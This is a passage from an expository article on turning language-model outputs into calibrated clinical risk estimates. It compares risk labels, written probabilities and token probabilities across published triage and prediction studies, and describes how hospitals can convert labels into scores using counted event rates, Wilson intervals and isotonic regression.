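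In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the 60 cases to six other models. On the four emergency cases, these models gave too low a label 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with one letter.

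The free answers were less alarming than the 50% suggests, because all those scored as too low advised care the same day, which the scorers had to count as "24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told patients to check their glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A doctor might well give the same advice over the telephone, but it doesn't fit any of the four labels.

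More recent models have done better on related questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on respiratory problems in which ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 7 of 150 answers and Grok 4.1 in 20. Among the 50 answers about high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 understated it in 4 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

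Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used the ChatGPT Health cases to find out whether models go wrong in estimating the risk or in acting on the estimate. They asked models for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one query and for a recommendation in another. Comparing the answers reveals the threshold a model acts on. A model that recommends emergency care whenever its estimate exceeds 10% treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

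The models' probabilities ranked the cases very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on cases with a clear answer. One of the models was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health. When Yamin and colleagues told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without sending more of the other patients to hospital. They conclude that unstated priorities explain much of ChatGPT Health's poor performance.

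That conclusion is plausible but probably too strong. Lowering a threshold normally brings more false alarms, so an improvement without more of them suggests that the model's original decisions didn't consistently follow its estimates. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. They also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because the version in the original study was no longer available.

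Their probabilities also depend on value judgements. Whether a patient "needs emergency care" depends on how bad the possible outcomes are, and the correct answers came from physicians' judgements, not from what happened to patients. A question such as "What is the chance of respiratory failure within 48 hours?" would separate the forecast from the decision more clearly, and a hospital could check the answer against its records.

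### Do models respond to stated costs?

Labels can work as advice only if a model changes them correctly when someone states the costs of errors. Star Liu and colleagues tested this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They gave four models the records of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was HIGH or LOW. The prompts stated the cost of a missed case relative to that of a false alarm, using 11 ratios between 20 to 1 and 1 to 20, each worded in three ways. A model that followed the decision rule would answer HIGH above a risk of about 5% when the ratio was 20 to 1, and only above about 95% when it was 1 to 20.

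The researchers first checked whether the models had the necessary information. A simple statistical test on each model's activations (the numbers its layers pass on as it processes a prompt) could rank the women by risk with an AUC of about 0.83, which matches conventional classifiers on these data. The activations also differed according to which error the prompt described as worse, although in the early layers this may only reflect the prompts' different wording.

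Liu and colleagues then looked at how strongly each model favoured HIGH over LOW as the costs changed. Their "mirror test" checks the direction of the change. Raising the cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should move the model towards HIGH, and raising the cost of a false alarm by the same amount should move it towards LOW. A model that merely reacts to a larger number will move the same way both times. The "coherence test" checks whether the preference for HIGH rises steadily as the stated costs favour it more.

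Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both tests. These were the two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, with the original wording. Both models failed when the researchers rephrased the same penalties. With one rephrasing, raising the penalty for a missed case moved Qwen-2.5-32B towards HIGH for only 2 of the 768 women.

When the prompt gave no costs, all four models favoured HIGH, but to different degrees.

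| Model | HIGH among women who developed diabetes | HIGH among women who did not | Likelihood ratio of HIGH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% | 1.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% | 1.8 |

In a population where 30% of women develop diabetes, a HIGH from these models would raise a woman's probability only to between 37% and 43%. The models could rank the women by risk much better than those figures suggest, but their threshold for HIGH was so low that the label carried little information.

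These models date from 2024, and even the larger two are small by 2026 standards. They also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. Yamin and colleagues got better results from newer models, using cost ratios from 100:1 to 1:100. GPT-5.4 followed the stated costs closely even with minimal reasoning. The DeepSeek models did so when allowed to reason, but without reasoning they and GPT-5-mini hardly responded to the costs. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, particularly when the costs were very unequal. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to test a small model before trusting its advice, but not evidence that language models in general can't weigh costs.

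### Should a label include values?

The best argument for labels that include value judgments is that people often need to know what to do. A patient who learns that she has a 12% chance of a serious illness may not know whether to call an ambulance. Wynants and colleagues, who generally prefer continuous risks, accept that risk groups tied to recommendations help in emergencies, when there is little time to deliberate.

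But someone has to choose the values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Brownstein, Balicer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of models on 50 clinical dilemmas in which both options were medically reasonable. Most models' priorities fell within the range among a panel of US physicians, but the models were highly consistent even on cases that sharply divided the physicians. A single model used everywhere would apply its own priorities to every patient, without the variation that patients encounter among doctors.

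Combining a probability and a value judgment in one word also makes mistakes harder to find. If a model gives 100 patients a 3% risk and 20 of them have the event, the estimates were clearly too low. But when three of 100 patients labeled High have the event, the model may have overestimated their risk, or the label may have been justified because the disease is deadly. A hospital that applies its own threshold to such a label could also count the seriousness of the disease twice, once in the label and again in the threshold.

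Separate probabilities also make decisions easier to adapt. When waiting lists grow, false alarms do more harm because they delay care for patients who need it. A hospital with saved probabilities can raise its threshold the same day. If it has only labels, it must run the model again, and the model may not adjust them correctly for the greater harm.

So the record should hold the probability of a defined event, and the advice should come from a threshold that the hospital has chosen and written down. Staff in a hurry can still see "send to the emergency department now" on the screen. The hospital may need to adjust the threshold to the model, because most models that Yamin and colleagues tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities. They suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases, decide how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, and pick the threshold that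 does the least total harm. If a model reports small risks as twice their true size, a hospital that wants to act at a true risk of 5% should set the threshold at 10%.

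## Asking the model for a number instead of a label

A hospital that wants to store a probability and apply its own threshold can ask the model for the probability directly. The model can write a number in its answer, or software can ask it a question with a few permitted answers, such as yes and no, and read the probability the model assigns to each.

### Written probabilities

To get a written probability, the user gives the model the patient's record and asks for the probability of an event within a given period, for example "What is the probability, from 0 to 1, that this patient will die during this hospital stay?" Software then extracts the number from the reply. It must handle replies such as "10 to 20%" or "under 5%", refusals, and a reply of "20" on a scale that ends at 1. The method works with any model, even one available only through a website, as in the brain haemorrhage study.

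*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) prevents non-numeric replies by starting the model's answer with "0." and then twice appending the most probable numeric continuation. This requires more control over the model than a chat website allows.

### Token probabilities

*System1-Arena* (2026) describes how to read the probabilities of the possible next tokens (words or word pieces) from open models. The prompt contains one question, the permitted answers and an instruction to reply only with one of those answers. It ends where the reply would begin, and software reads the probability of each permitted answer at that point.

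"HIGH", "High" and "high" are usually different tokens, and a leading space can create another. *TabSHAP* (2026) warns that results become unstable if software reads only one of them. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for its next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| HIGH | 0.30 |
| High | 0.30 |
| high | 0.03 |
| LOW | 0.24 |
| Low | 0.02 |
| low | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.10 |

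The probabilities of the different spellings of HIGH add up to 0.63, and those of LOW add up to 0.27. Dividing 0.63 by their sum, 0.90, gives HIGH a share of 70%. Counting only the all-capitals spellings would give 0.30 / 0.54, or 56%.

The share doesn't show how much probability went to other answers. If the two sums were 0.0063 and 0.0027, the share would still be 70%, even though the model would almost certainly write something else, perhaps a refusal. The total of the two sums is therefore worth saving along with the share.

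Software also needs a rule for which tokens count as spellings of a label. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a model that screens text for safety risks, checks the most probable tokens and counts any that contain "yes" or "no", ignoring case. That rule would also count "not" and "unknown" as no, and a similar rule for LOW would count "below". *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* uses fixed lists of spellings chosen in advance, which is safer.

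It is harder to get a probability for a long answer because the model builds it from several tokens. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", that one model split into five tokens. Uncertainty was very high for the first token, "Ant", and very low for the rest, so an average over all five would hide the uncertainty in the first. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, which preserves that uncertainty. Using the letters A and B for the answers avoids the problem, but models tend to favour an answer for its position in the list. Cruz and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders and averaged the results.

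Many commercial services reveal few token probabilities or none. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's API showed at most the five most probable tokens and that Gemini's showed none. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how models classify moral values, had access to the 20 most probable tokens and gave the chosen answer a probability of 100% whenever the opposite answer was not among them. For a rare event, that rule would assign a risk of zero to every patient whose "yes" was not among the top 20, so those patients could not be ranked against each other.

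Token probabilities for Low, Moderate and High measure how likely the model is to output each word, not the patient's risk. The question should therefore be whether the event will occur, with yes and no as the answers.

### The next word and the next event

Even with a yes-or-no question, the probability a model gives to the word "yes" may not match the probability of the event. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of dying in hospital. If a hundred good doctors had to predict, yes or no, whether she would die, nearly all would say no. A model that imitated them perfectly would put almost all its probability on "no", and software that treated the probability of "yes" as the risk would store a value near zero. The same model might write "20%" if asked for a number.

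The mismatch gets worse when a model reasons before it answers, as most leading models now do. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two open models whether each of 3,228 intensive care patients would die in hospital. When the models answered without reasoning first, the probability of the favoured answer ranged from 50% to 100%. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned first, that probability was never below 99.98%. In 72% of cases, its reasoning ended by stating a conclusion, such as that the patient was likely to die, which made the next word almost certain.

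Jang and colleagues then trained a small model to write out the evidence for survival and for death, then produce the answer token without first stating a verdict. Leaving out the verdict was not enough by itself, since the model's expected calibration error (ECE) still averaged 0.180 over five datasets after the first stage of training. The average fell to 0.038 only after a second stage that rewarded the model for separating patients who had the event from those who did not. The final model ranked patients about as well as specialised prediction models.

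### How well the numbers forecast

Cruz and colleagues made the first large comparison of the two methods. They gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 people in a US Census survey and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. This task resembles predicting a future event because the facts leave the answer uncertain even for a perfect forecaster.

| Model | AUC: token, written | ECE: token, written | Brier score: token, written |
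|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.24, 0.05 | 0.24, 0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.21, 0.11 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86, 0.84 | 0.27, 0.25 | 0.27, 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86, 0.82 | 0.20, 0.27 | 0.20, 0.24 |

About 37% of these people earned more than $50,000, so predicting 37% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.233. GPT-4o mini's token probabilities ranked people well but scored slightly worse than that. When the model wrote its probability as a number instead, the ranking was a little less accurate but the score was far better.

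A base model has only been trained to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. The base models gave token probabilities bunched around 50%, and the tuned ones gave values near 0 or 100%, even when the facts were weak evidence about income. Asking for a written number improved calibration for most of the tuned models but not reliably for the base ones. This favours the written number, since people mostly use tuned models. Later studies of patients give less encouraging results for both methods, at least with older models.

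*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B on the records of 660 patients at a US hospital, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% an irregular heartbeat and 11% heart failure. Gao and colleagues turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked the models about each disease. They allowed only the answers "A. Yes" and "B. No" for the token method, while for the written method they asked how likely the patient was to have the disease. The average AUC was 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for written ones, so neither method ranked patients meaningfully better than chance. Gao and colleagues conclude that next-word probability is not pre-test probability, which is a doctor's estimate, before further tests, of how likely a patient is to have a disease.

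The conclusion is sound, but the experiment may make token probabilities look worse than they are. All the values fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, whereas instruction-tuned models in other studies gave values near 0 or 100%, so the narrow range could partly reflect how the researchers extracted or rescaled the numbers. The nearly constant values had an ECE of only 0.07 for sepsis, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional model trained on the same patients, because a third happens to be fairly close to 43%.

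Small changes to the prompt drastically changed the written numbers. For heart failure, Llama 3 70B's ECE was 0.77. Since 11% of the patients had the disease, an error that large means the model's average estimate was at least 66%. When the researchers added each patient's sex to the prompt, the ECE fell to 0.01, so the average estimate must have dropped to about 11%. The patients' sex could not justify such a change. A hospital that tested only the second prompt might have concluded that the model was almost perfectly calibrated.

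*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared probabilities written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those from a conventional model trained on local data. The conventional model used boosted decision trees, which combine many simple if-then rules. One task was to predict which patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. The other was to predict, from the MIMIC-IV records of a Boston hospital, which emergency patients would move to intensive care within 24 hours. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each assessed 1,500 randomly chosen patients per task.

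| Model | Discharge: AUC | Discharge: Brier score | Intensive care: AUC | Intensive care: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five similar cases | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

GPT-4's Brier score for discharge was no better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% for everyone. For intensive care, GPT-3.5 ranked patients less accurately than GPT-4 did but had a much better Brier score, which is possible because forecasts near zero score well when an event is rare.

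The discharge task gave the trees an advantage that has little to do with medical judgement. Fifteen of its inputs came from logs of what staff did in the hospital's computer system. The trees could learn from local data which of these actions tend to come before a discharge, but a language model could not. Brown and colleagues also asked for a prediction and the likelihood that it was correct, which then has to be converted into the probability of the event.

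A more recent model did better on at least one task. Jang and colleagues asked three models for written probabilities on two public sets of intensive care records. In one set, 14.2% of patients died in hospital, and in the other, 4.0% developed sepsis within six hours.

| Model and event | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, death | 0.839 | 0.085 | 0.103 | 0.122 |
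| gpt-oss-120b, death | 0.812 | 0.263 | 0.185 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-4B, death | 0.697 | 0.427 | 0.309 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.1, sepsis | 0.722 | 0.161 | 0.084 | 0.039 |
| gpt-oss-120b, sepsis | 0.642 | 0.321 | 0.187 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-4B, sepsis | 0.566 | 0.679 | 0.527 | 0.039 |

GPT-5.1's forecasts of death scored about 15% better than always forecasting the base rate, without any fine-tuning on these patients. However, researchers have used the death records since 2012, so GPT-5.1's training data may have included them, which would make this result look better than it should. GPT-5.1's forecasts of sepsis scored more than twice as badly as the base rate. The ECE implies that they averaged between 12% and 20%, three to five times the true rate. So the same model can give usable probabilities for one event and badly inflated ones for a rarer event.

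Bigan and Dufour chose three datasets published after their models' training data ended, to guard against the models having already seen the data. One recorded deaths within 30 days among 1,205 patients with sepsis, and the others recorded the spread of stomach cancer and the type of leukaemia. They put 10, 20 or 50 example patients with known outcomes in the prompt, and read the token probability of the answer for 400 other patients. With ten examples, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.94, better than conventional models trained on the same ten patients. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the names of the measurements with codes and removed all mention of medicine, so it came from what the models had learned in training.

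This ranking is much better than the one Gao and colleagues found with an earlier Llama model of the same size. The difference may be due to the examples, the diseases, or the way of extracting the numbers. But the token probabilities were again close to 0 or 100%, and their Brier scores were very poor until the researchers recalibrated them, as the next section describes.

### Why exam results don't settle the question

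Studies of medical exam questions favour token probabilities much more strongly. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. For GPT-4o, the token probability of the chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the written confidence. For Phi-3-Mini, the weakest model, the AUCs were 0.71 and 0.51. All nine models typically wrote a confidence above 80, whether they were right or wrong.

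In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues had small models choose among seven diagnoses for published case reports. The probability a model assigned to its chosen diagnosis separated right diagnoses from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.760. Asking the model repeatedly and measuring how often its answers agreed gave an AUC of only 0.584, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

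Reasoning models are also overconfident in the confidence they state. Wang and colleagues collected answers to mathematics problems from three such models, and the models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers. They then trained one model with a reward based on the Brier score. Its calibration improved, but its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better. On a harder set of problems, the model's success rate fell by 39.1%, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Wang and colleagues explain that such training can adjust only the values that a model outputs during training, and the model almost never output low ones.

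None of these results concerns the risk of a future event. An exam question has a right answer, so a model that knew enough medicine would be right to answer with 100% confidence. Even that model could not be certain whether a particular patient will die, and the best forecast for her may be 20%. A method that does well on exams by pushing confidence towards 100% for familiar questions could therefore do badly on patients. Conversely, the high confidence that is a fault in mathematics could be correct for patients. If 3% of patients have an event, a good forecaster should be more than 90% confident in "no" for nearly all of them.

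### When a number works like a label

A model produces "20%" much as it produces "Moderate", by choosing a likely next token, and it may choose from a short list in both cases. Jang and colleagues counted the different values that two models gave for the 3,228 intensive care patients when answering without reasoning.

| Model and method | Different values | Share of patients given the most common value | Share given the seven most common |
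|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, written | 55 | 37.0% | 75.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, token | 1,375 | 2.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, written | 37 | 32.9% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, token | 137 | 2.3% | 14.0% |

Nearly 1,200 of the patients got the same written number from gpt-oss-120b. For either model, two patients picked at random have about a one in six chance of sharing a written value, the same as with six labels used equally often. The written numbers are still finer than the three labels in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, where 54% of pairs shared a label, but much coarser than you would expect from a scale of 0 to 100.

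*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research showing that speakers treat multiples of 5 as approximations and choose round numbers when they don't know the exact value. Language models learn from human text, so a model's "20%" may mean little more than "fairly unlikely". As with a label, the risk it corresponds to has to be estimated from the event rate among patients who were given that number.

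The clustering matters most for rare events. A model that writes only multiples of 5 has to give 0% or 5% to a patient whose risk is 2%, so it can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk. Asking for decimals would produce more values but, like telling the model to avoid round numbers, might add digits but no information. Token probabilities also take many different values, but these help only if patients with slightly higher values have the event more often.

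### Numbers and labels for the same patients

The brain haemorrhage study is the most direct comparison of numbers and labels from a current model. Grouping GPT-5.5's written probabilities into bands made its ranking of patients slightly worse, but the study did not report how well the model's labels would have predicted the complication if they had been fairly converted into probabilities.

Jang and colleagues' results allow another comparison of labels with numbers, because a yes-or-no answer is a label. They had gpt-oss-120b reason about each patient ten times and used the share of answers that predicted death as the forecast. On the same dataset, they also asked for a single written probability.

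| Forecast of death | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten yes-or-no answers | 0.760 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| Ten answers, told to weigh both sides | 0.755 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| One written probability | 0.766 | 0.244 | 0.174 |

Asking the model once for a number worked about as well as asking it ten times for a label, with roughly a tenth of the computation. Repeated labels became better than the written number at identifying the patients who died only after about 30 attempts. But about 13% of patients in this dataset died, and giving everyone that base rate would produce a Brier score of about 0.115, which is better (lower) than any of the three methods achieved. The written number therefore took less computation to rank patients, but it was not accurate as a probability.

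No published study of a current model appears to have fairly compared numbers with three risk labels. To do so, researchers would ask for the label and the number in separate chats, so that neither influenced the other. They would use half of the patients to measure the event rate for each label and to calibrate the numbers, then score both on the other half. Comparing raw numbers with the labels' midpoints would test two arbitrary scales, and comparing raw numbers with measured event rates would favour the labels, as it did in the pesticide study.

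Until someone runs that test, a hospital has a practical reason to ask for the number, because software can convert a saved 12% into any label later but can't recover it from "Moderate". The number needs checking against outcomes as much as the label does, and GPT-5.1's sepsis forecasts suggest that it needs a separate check for each event.

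## Ways to convert labels into calibrated scores

Many users still have labels to convert because they stored a model's answers without numbers or because doctors wrote the labels. The methods differ mainly in the data they need. A table that sets a probability for each label in advance needs no data, but the more accurate methods need data from patients with known outcomes, and one also requires retraining the model.

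### Tables written in advance

Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) reviewed calibration methods in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* and ran their own tests, in which models answered quiz questions and rated their confidence in words. The researchers used a fixed table to turn the words into probabilities.

| Very low | Low | Somewhat low | Medium | Somewhat high | High | Very high |
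|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 45% | 50% | 65% | 70% | 100% |

These numbers can create calibration error by themselves. Suppose a model rates its confidence "very high" for 60 answers, "high" for 30 and "medium" for 10, and gets 54, 21 and 4 of them right. Its accuracy is 90%, 70% and 40%, but the table assigns 100%, 70% and 50%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.07. Changing "very high" from 100% to 90% would lower the ECE to 0.01 without changing the model's ratings or answers.

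With this table, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.20 on trivia questions and 0.34 on questions that people had typed into Google. The published figures don't separate the model's contribution to these errors from the table's.

Abbasli and colleagues' table is for confidence in answers and would work badly for patients' risks. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, converting Low, Moderate and High to 30%, 50% and 70% gives a Brier score of 0.151, which is worse than the 0.121 from the midpoints and the 0.090 from giving everyone the base rate. Converting "very low" to 0% is also risky, because a treatment rule would never select a patient with that label, however low the rule's threshold.

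A table can also come from research on what people understand by each phrase. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used one to train models to hedge. They collected ten answers to each question from a model and measured what percentage of the other answers were compatible with a given one. To that answer they added the phrase that people associate with the percentage, such as "likely" for 55 to 70% and "certain" for anything above 90%. Training on these examples made the models' hedges match the consistency of their answers much better. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, OLMo2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78.

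This training doesn't account for how often the answers are right, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times will learn to label it certain. The table is also too coarse for rare events. It uses "impossible" for every probability up to 10%, which would include the average patient's risk of death in the MedJev data, where 2.6% died in hospital. A survey-based table is useful for choosing words that readers will understand, but someone has to find the right probability first.

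### Treating a phrase as a range of probabilities

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that preserves readers' disagreement about what a phrase means, which is lost when the phrase is converted to a single number. In a survey of 142 radiologists, for example, 17.6% took "possibly" to mean 10 to 25%, while 16.9% took it to mean 25 to 75%.

Wang and colleagues represent each phrase with a Beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Its mean is a / (a + b), and it gets narrower as a and b grow. For instance, "Maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), which has a mean of 50%, with about 30% of its weight between 40% and 60% and about 10% below 20%.

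To measure calibration, they divide the scale into 100 bins and spread each case over them according to the curve for its phrase. One "maybe" case then counts as 0.30 of a case in the bins from 40% to 60% and as 0.10 of a case in the bins below 20%. For each bin,

event rate = total weight of the cases with the event / total weight of all cases

The ECE then follows from these bins in the usual way.

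This version of the ECE can be high even when a phrase's average meaning is exactly right. Suppose a radiologist writes "maybe" for 100 patients and 50 of them have the disease. Software that converts "maybe" to 50% makes no calibration error. But this ECE spreads the cases over the bins, and the event rate is 50% in every bin, including those near 10% and 90%, so the ECE comes to about 0.19. Readers would be off by that much on average if their interpretations of "maybe" followed the curve. This ECE is therefore a sensible measure for reports that people read, but it overstates the error for software that uses one number per phrase.

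The next step is to look for phrases that would work better. For every pair of phrases, Wang and colleagues calculate

cost of replacing one phrase with another = (ECE after the replacement − ECE now) / share of cases with the first phrase

A negative cost is an improvement. The method then uses optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost way to move quantities between places, to calculate how often to replace each phrase with another. A penalty discourages large changes in how often each phrase appears. The result might be advice to change 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe", although the method can't identify which 30%.

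Wang and colleagues tested this method on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital, treating the more detailed CT report as the truth. The radiologists tended to be underconfident with phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident with "likely". Applying the method to oedema (fluid in the lungs) would mean replacing both "present" and "likely" with "may".

Suppose, for example, that radiologists write "likely oedema" on 100 X-ray reports and CT confirms it in 45 cases. If readers take "likely" to mean about 75% and "may" to mean about 50%, changing the wording to "may represent oedema" reduces the gap between the wording and the confirmed rate from 30 points to 5. These figures are invented, but in the study the recommended changes lowered both the ECE and the Brier score on reports set aside for testing.

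The replacement also loses information, because readers can no longer distinguish "present" from "likely". Wang and colleagues therefore warn against turning every "present" into "maybe". They haven't tested whether radiologists would follow such advice. Software can avoid the problem by keeping the original word and storing 45% next to it.

The results may not apply to most X-rays, since all these patients had a CT scan within 12 hours of the X-ray. Doctors may have ordered many of the scans because the X-ray was unclear.

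Wang and colleagues also applied the method to language models, which chose from 12 phrases to express confidence in their answers. The two tests used science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They converted each phrase to the mean of its curve and calculated the ordinary ECE. They also tried histogram binning, which groups similar forecasts and assigns each group the observed rate of correct answers.

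| Model and questions | ECE, original phrases | ECE, replaced phrases | ECE, histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SciQ | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SciQ | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TruthfulQA | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

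Replacing phrases helped a lot when the original calibration was poor, but histogram binning, which is much simpler, did about as well or better. Neither method could add information that the phrases lacked. On TruthfulQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's calibrated phrases had a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.22 from a constant forecast of 33%, the share of questions it answered correctly.

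In another comparison, a table based on the University of Illinois survey did worse than a list of phrases and curves written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ECE on SciQ was 0.20 with the survey table and 0.11 with its own list. Claude and Gemini also did better with GPT-4o's list, so the advantage didn't depend on models interpreting their own words. But the table and the list contained different phrases, and the comparison used the spread-out version of the ECE, which penalises a survey whose respondents disagree. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the survey's average numbers were wrong.

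### Counting events under each label

The most direct way to find the right number for a label is to measure it. A hospital can run its exact prompt on past patients and use the event rate among patients given each label as that label's score. If 100 of 200 patients labelled High were readmitted within 30 days, the score for High is 50%.

A measured rate is uncertain, especially when few patients have the label. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For an observed rate p among n patients, its limits are

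(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Events and patients | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30 to 70% |
| 100 of 200 | 50% | 43 to 57% |
| 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3 to 3.6% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0 to 16% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0 to 1.9% |

In the readmission example at the start, nurses phone every patient whose risk is at least 40%. The observed readmission rate is 50% whether 10 of 20 High patients are readmitted or 100 of 200, but only the larger sample lets the hospital be confident that the true risk for High patients is above 40%.

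An event rate estimated from even a small sample is usually more accurate than a midpoint that is far from the true rate. If the true event rate under a label is r, an estimate from n randomly chosen patients adds r(1 − r)/n to the label's Brier score on average. In the example of 1,000 patients, estimating each rate from a separate sample of 20 patients per label would add about 0.0035 to the overall score, while the midpoints added 0.050. A hospital can therefore replace its midpoints before it has a large study, though it should keep recording outcomes to improve the estimates.

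When an event is rare, a group of patients may have none by chance. If none of 200 patients labelled Low died, the hospital shouldn't store a risk of 0%, because the true rate could be nearly 2%. One remedy is to add imaginary patients who die at the base rate. If the base rate is 2.6%, 20 such patients add 0.52 deaths, and the stored risk becomes 0.52/220, or about 0.2%.

In small samples, the observed rates can also be in the wrong order. Suppose the event occurs in 2 of 100 Low patients (2%), 12 of 60 Moderate patients (20%) and 3 of 20 High patients (15%). Isotonic regression finds the closest set of rates that never falls from Low to High. Here it pools Moderate and High, which have 15 events among 80 patients, and gives both 18.75%. This is reasonable because the reversal is probably due to chance, as the interval for High runs from 5% to 36%. If the reversal persisted in thousands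 of patients, pooling would hide a problem with the labels, and the hospital should find out why the model was using High for patients at lower risk.

Abbasli and colleagues warn that isotonic regression and histogram binning need a lot of data. This is a bigger obstacle for forecasts on a 0 to 100 scale than for three labels, which require estimating only three rates.

The result also depends on the target the scores are fitted to. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, had three language models grade diagnoses from a South African hospital, then used isotonic regression to align the models' grades with those of expert panels. This calibrates the grades to expert opinion, so a hospital that wants to forecast deaths has to fit its scores to deaths instead.

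### When to count again

The hospital should repeat the count when it changes the model version, the prompt or the patient population. In Abbasli and colleagues' tests, asking the model to reason before answering raised GPT-5.2's ECE on trivia from 0.20 to 0.31 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's ECE on the Google questions from 0.15 to 0.07. The tests used the same table of numbers throughout, so a table that suits one prompt may not suit another. For a new population, the hospital can use the old rates, adjusted with likelihood ratios, as a starting point until it has enough local outcomes.

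Regular checks also catch changes the provider makes without notice. Suppose the stored rate for High is 49%, but only 30 of the next 100 High patients have the event. The Wilson interval for the new rate is 22 to 40%, so the stored rate is probably out of date.

The event rate under High may fall because the hospital acted on the forecasts, rather than because they got worse. For example, nurses might phone the High patients and prevent some readmissions. If the hospital then lowered the score for High, it might stop the calls that caused the improvement. To avoid this, it could compare patients who got a call with similar patients who didn't, or use rates from before the calls began.

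### Calibrating first and choosing bands afterwards

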